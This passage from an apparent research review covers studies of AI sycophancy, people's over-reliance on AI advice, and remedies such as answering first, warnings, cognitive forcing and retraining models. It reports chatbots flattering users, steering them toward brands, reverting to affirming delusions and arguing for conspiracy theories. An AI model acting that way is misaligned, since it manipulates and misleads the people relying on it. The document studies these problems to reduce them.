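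The results on the economic tasks don't rule this out. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.07 on tasks with a moral side, which is not clearly different from zero, and by 0.16 on the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and most of the moral tasks involved small sums and strangers rather than politics or family. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identities are involved.

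They also measured decisions, many of which could cost participants money, while the political experiments measured ratings that participants could change without losing money. People may give more attention to an unwelcome fact when ignoring it could lower their pay. The researchers did not vary the payments at random, so this explanation is a guess.

Three-minute chats also can't show what happens after months of use. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal decisions, such as ending a friendship. People with a sycophantic chatbot felt surer of their perspective than people with a challenging one, but not significantly surer than people with a neutral one. Certainty did not build up from one conversation to the next. Unlike the agreeable chatbots in the political experiments, the sycophantic chatbot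 did not make people rate themselves more favourably against the average person than the neutral one did.

The researchers did find other harm. People who used the sycophantic chatbot reported being less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The chatbot kept no memory between conversations, and people chose a topic from a list each time, so a belief had less chance to grow than in the simulations' long conversations on one subject.

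### How much agreement people want

Studies also seem to conflict on whether users like sycophancy. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03 points). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, and the researchers gave a few of them the chatbot they chose. These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant. They are good evidence that people don't strongly prefer extra sycophancy, but they don't do much to show that people dislike it.

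Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose which to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. These people were more likely than the others to say that the chatbot they chose had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

The results fit together once they are arranged by how agreeable the compared chatbots were:

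| Study | Comparison | Which one people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Approving or critical | Approving |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging | Sycophantic |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary or "objective" | Ordinary |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary or more sycophantic | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary or more sycophantic | Ordinary, very slightly |

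People prefer an agreeable chatbot to a critical or strictly neutral one, but ordinary chatbots are already about as agreeable as people like. The neutral chatbot in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues was much less agreeable than an ordinary one, because a second LLM had removed validating language from its replies. A company could attract users by making a chatbot like that more agreeable, but it would gain little by doing the same to an ordinary chatbot.

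What people want from the conversation probably matters too. Someone deciding how to invest $1,000 wants a useful answer, and the more sycophantic chatbot gave fewer facts and mentioned the correct answer less often. People may have rated it lower for that reason, rather than because they disliked being agreed with. Someone describing a painful break-up may mainly want to feel understood, and may want more agreement than someone choosing investments. Nobody has yet compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one on such personal problems.

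## What reduces misplaced trust and overconfidence

Researchers have tried to reduce the harm from wrong AI advice by changing the model that produces it and by intervening before, while, and after people read it. Most remedies aim to stop people from following wrong advice, but they can also lead people to reject correct advice.

### When less reliance lowers accuracy

Suppose a person answers 1,000 two-option questions. She would get 70% right alone, the AI gets 90% right, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, she follows the AI 80% of the time. A remedy then makes her more sceptical of all the AI's advice, so when they disagree she follows the AI only 50% of the time.

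| Who is right at first | Questions | Her right answers before the remedy | Her right answers after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 630 | 630 | 630 |
| Only the AI | 270 | 216 | 135 |
| Only the person | 70 | 14 | 35 |
| Neither | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 860 | 800 |

She now switches from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one 35 times instead of 56, but she rejects 135 of its useful corrections instead of 54, so her accuracy falls from 86% to 80%. An experiment that counted only how often she followed wrong advice would make the remedy look like a success.

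If a remedy lowers reliance equally on right and wrong advice, its effect on two-option questions is:

change in accuracy = fall in reliance × (person's accuracy − AI's accuracy)

Here that is 0.3 × (70% − 90%), or −6 percentage points. Such a remedy helps only people who are more accurate than the AI. With an AI that was right 60% of the time, she would gain 3 points. A more selective remedy could help even with the more accurate AI. She would score 87.6% if she followed the AI's advice in 50% of the disagreements where it was wrong and 78% of those where it was right.

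### Answering before seeing the advice

People who commit to an answer first have something to compare the advice with. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested this with 240 student teachers at a Chinese university. They read 12 classroom scenarios and for each chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched an expert panel's. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The experts thought silence alone was poor evidence of disengagement, whereas the misleading advice was to treat it as a problem and call on pupils at random.

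One group answered first, then saw an AI recommendation and gave a final answer. A second group saw the recommendation before answering, and a third had no AI. Half of the recommendations were right and half were misleading, and both kinds sounded professional.

| | Answered first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
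| Right after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Overconfidence after misleading advice | 17 points | 32 points |

When the advice was misleading, people who answered before seeing it did about as well as the group without AI, while those who saw it first did worse. Answering first didn't make people less confident, though. Judging from the figures, confidence after misleading advice averaged about 70% in both groups. Those who answered first were less overconfident because more of their answers were right.

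When the advice is good, the loss of accuracy from answering first is less certain than the one-point difference in the table suggests. After statistical adjustment, people who answered first had 18% lower odds of a right answer, with a 95% confidence interval from 40% lower to 13% higher. The result is therefore compatible with no loss or a substantial one. By the raw percentages, answering first improves accuracy overall if the AI is wrong more than about 6% of the time. If the adjusted estimate is closer to the truth, the AI would have to be wrong more than about 22% of the time.

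Answering before seeing the AI's advice may make people more likely to reject correct advice. In an experiment by Küper and colleagues, all the dermatologists rated each lesion before seeing the AI's rating, and they mostly kept their own answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it doesn't show that answering first caused their resistance. Answering first also doesn't always protect people from wrong advice. In an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists who read the image first still gave up a correct reading for the AI's wrong one in about a third of cases.

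Another version of this remedy lets people decide whether to see the advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who asked for the AI's advice were more likely to follow it, right or wrong, than people who saw it automatically. Those who did not ask for it did better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. People probably asked when they were unsure and least able to spot an error.

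About two weeks later, Yan also tested the student teachers without AI. Those who had answered first got 47.2% of new scenarios right, while those who had seen the advice first got 40.8% right, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Warnings before the advice

Warning people takes less effort than asking them for an extra answer. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute tested warnings using the made-up disease from their earlier experiments. As before, the AI always mislabelled samples with one mixture of dark and light cells. The table shows how often people misclassified those samples, first with the AI's labels and then without them.

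| Experiment and message | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% of the recommendations are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: general warning that AI can be biased and wrong | 17% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: the same general warning | 32% | 15% |
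| 3: never had AI labels | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that it helps to emphasise an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy. Their first experiment, with 175 students, offers only weak support. The group told that the AI was "20% wrong" did not differ significantly from the group told that it was "80% correct". The "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the group given no accuracy information, but only in the second half of the AI phase.

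The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment (198 people), and reduced them about as much after the AI was removed. In the third (243 people), it made no significant difference while people had the AI. After the AI was removed, unwarned AI users differed significantly from people who had never had it, while warned users did not. But warned and unwarned users did not differ significantly from each other, so this is only suggestive evidence that the warning's benefit lasted. The unaided phase also came straight after the AI phase, and none of these experiments tested whether people still remembered the warning a week later.

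Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong did not stop people from following its wrong labels either. In the first experiment, students given no accuracy information estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates, yet they followed its wrong labels most often.

The warnings did not noticeably increase errors on samples that the AI labelled correctly. But people could do this task well without help, so they had little to lose by ignoring good advice. The third experiment provides one small test of whether warnings reduce the benefit of good advice. On one type of sample that the AI labelled correctly, people without AI misclassified 13%, unwarned people with AI misclassified 3%, and warned people with AI misclassified 5%, so warned people still got most of the benefit.

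Warnings can do more damage when they are unwarranted. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people trusted a fair model less after reading that it might be biased.

### Stated uncertainty and explanations

A message such as "20% wrong" gives an AI's overall error rate, but people would benefit more from knowing which answers to doubt. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of the two-option questions it marks as confident and 70% of those it marks as uncertain, with equal numbers of each. A person who is right 75% of the time on both kinds should follow the AI when it is confident and her own judgment when it isn't, which would make her right 82.5% of the time. If she knew only that the AI was right 80% of the time overall, she would do best to follow it every time, which would make her right 80% of the time.

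Showing people an AI's uncertainty works only if they use that information well. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study saw the AI's probability for every condition, but its uncertain predictions still made them less accurate.

According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, studies consistently find that AI recommendations with simple explanations lead people to over-rely on the AI. The usual account is that people engage with the explanation only superficially. An explanation could reveal the step where the AI went wrong, but people may take the presence of a reason as a sign of competence without checking whether the reason is good. Vicente and Matute describe the evidence as more mixed, and cite a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

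Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on how easily people can check it. Suppose someone asks an AI whether 8,633 is a prime number. If the AI answers that it isn't, because 89 × 97 = 8,633, she can confirm this with one multiplication. If it wrongly answers that the number is prime because nothing from 2 to 92 divides it, the explanation sounds just as thorough, but she has to repeat the whole search to find the mistake.

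*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) adds that explanations can also work if they make checking more worthwhile, so the stakes matter too. This helps explain why an LLM's reasons may not keep a doctor from over-relying on it, since checking them requires redoing much of the diagnosis.

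An AI can also give an explanation without a recommendation, so that people have to draw their own conclusion. For example, it could point out an irregular edge on a skin lesion without calling the lesion malignant. People may think harder this way, but if they draw the wrong conclusion from the explanation, they lose the benefit of a correct recommendation.

### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing means designing a system to make people think before they accept its advice, for example by having them answer first or consider why the advice might be wrong. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists for a similar purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it with AI advice in *To trust or to think* (2021). *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that forcing reduced over-reliance more than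 ordinary explanations did, but that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

Later results have been less consistent. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 373-person experiment on judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. These people may need the most help. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and notes that doctors can stop paying attention to frequent warnings (alert fatigue).

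Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared warnings with and without forcing. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate AI monitored some participants' conversations and warned them when it detected such a tactic. Others learned about the tactics beforehand. Half of each of these groups also had to write a response to the prompts.

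Without any intervention, people followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. They followed 53.7% with live warnings and 63.0% with live warnings that required a written response. Only the simple live warning had a statistically significant effect. The two live versions did not differ significantly, so there is no good evidence that requiring a written response either strengthened or weakened the warning. Learning about the tactics beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance either.

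The live warning worked, but it didn't make people noticeably better at recognising manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, and participants flagged only 4% of sycophantic messages. Perhaps the warning made people more cautious about the recommendation without teaching them what was wrong with it. If so, it could also make them less likely to follow good advice. The compliance figures can't show whether it did, because they cover only recommendations that the chatbot was steering people towards.

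### Making the model less sycophantic

Remedies in the model require no extra effort from users. The simplest is to reword the request. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models agreed more with users who seemed committed to a position, and that turning users' statements into questions reduced sycophancy. Developers can instruct the model to rephrase statements as questions before answering. Users can also do this themselves by asking "Was my sister being unfair?" instead of saying she was.

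*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared several remedies for sycophancy on three models and two sets of questions. The two remedies that prompted the model to reason reduced sycophancy most in every case. For weaker models, limited ability in some languages seemed to restrict how much any prompt could help, since a model that can't answer a question correctly has little basis for contradicting a user who is wrong.

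Like UK AISI's tests, this study measured what models wrote, not what people believed after reading it. An instruction that halves sycophantic replies may reduce users' overconfidence by much less than half, particularly if models still select facts that favour the user in the remaining replies.

Instructions can also wear off during a conversation. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) had models talk with simulated users who held delusional beliefs. A model told to be honest clearly disagreed at first, but went back to affirming the delusion within a few turns. The same models criticised the claims correctly outside the conversation, so missing knowledge does not explain the reversal. Luthra suspects that a model's earlier agreement influences its later replies, but did not test this. Most of the tests used only one model.

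*Lost in Delusion* (2026) tested six LLMs in 4,200 generated conversations and found that they confirmed delusions less when they had to assess whether the user might be delusional and had explicit guidance on how to respond. These conversations had no real users either, so they can't show whether the better replies would have weakened anyone's delusion.

Developers can instead change the model's training. Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy by training models on artificial examples that included polite disagreement with false claims, as described in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2024). *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that training should reward justified disagreement and give less weight to user satisfaction when the two conflict. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) tested a narrower method, adjusting only the parts of a model most closely linked to sycophancy. This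 method beat others on several tests with a model of 9 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), but did worse on them with a 2-billion-parameter version.

Making models less sycophantic involves a trade-off similar to the one between over-reliance and under-reliance. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) warns that interventions inside a model may stop it from changing its position even when it should. For example, a chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours for a shop should change its answer when the owner corrects it. Developers therefore need to test whether a model accepts valid corrections as well as whether it resists false ones.

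There is less evidence on how such changes affect people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it much less persuasive when it argued for conspiracy theories. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people became more certain whichever chatbot they used, but the less sycophantic one may have improved their accuracy more. Making a chatbot openly disagreeable is a less promising way to reduce overconfidence, because disagreement has not consistently changed how certain people are, and people prefer chatbots that agree with them.

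### After the advice

In a study by Jones and colleagues, telling students which answers were right helped them resist an LLM with a bad record, but also made them easier to mislead when a previously reliable LLM was wrong. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that when an AI had led people to believe a conspiracy theory, a corrective conversation soon afterwards could undo that belief. Both remedies depend on someone knowing the right answer and telling the user, which rarely happens when people consult a chatbot alone.
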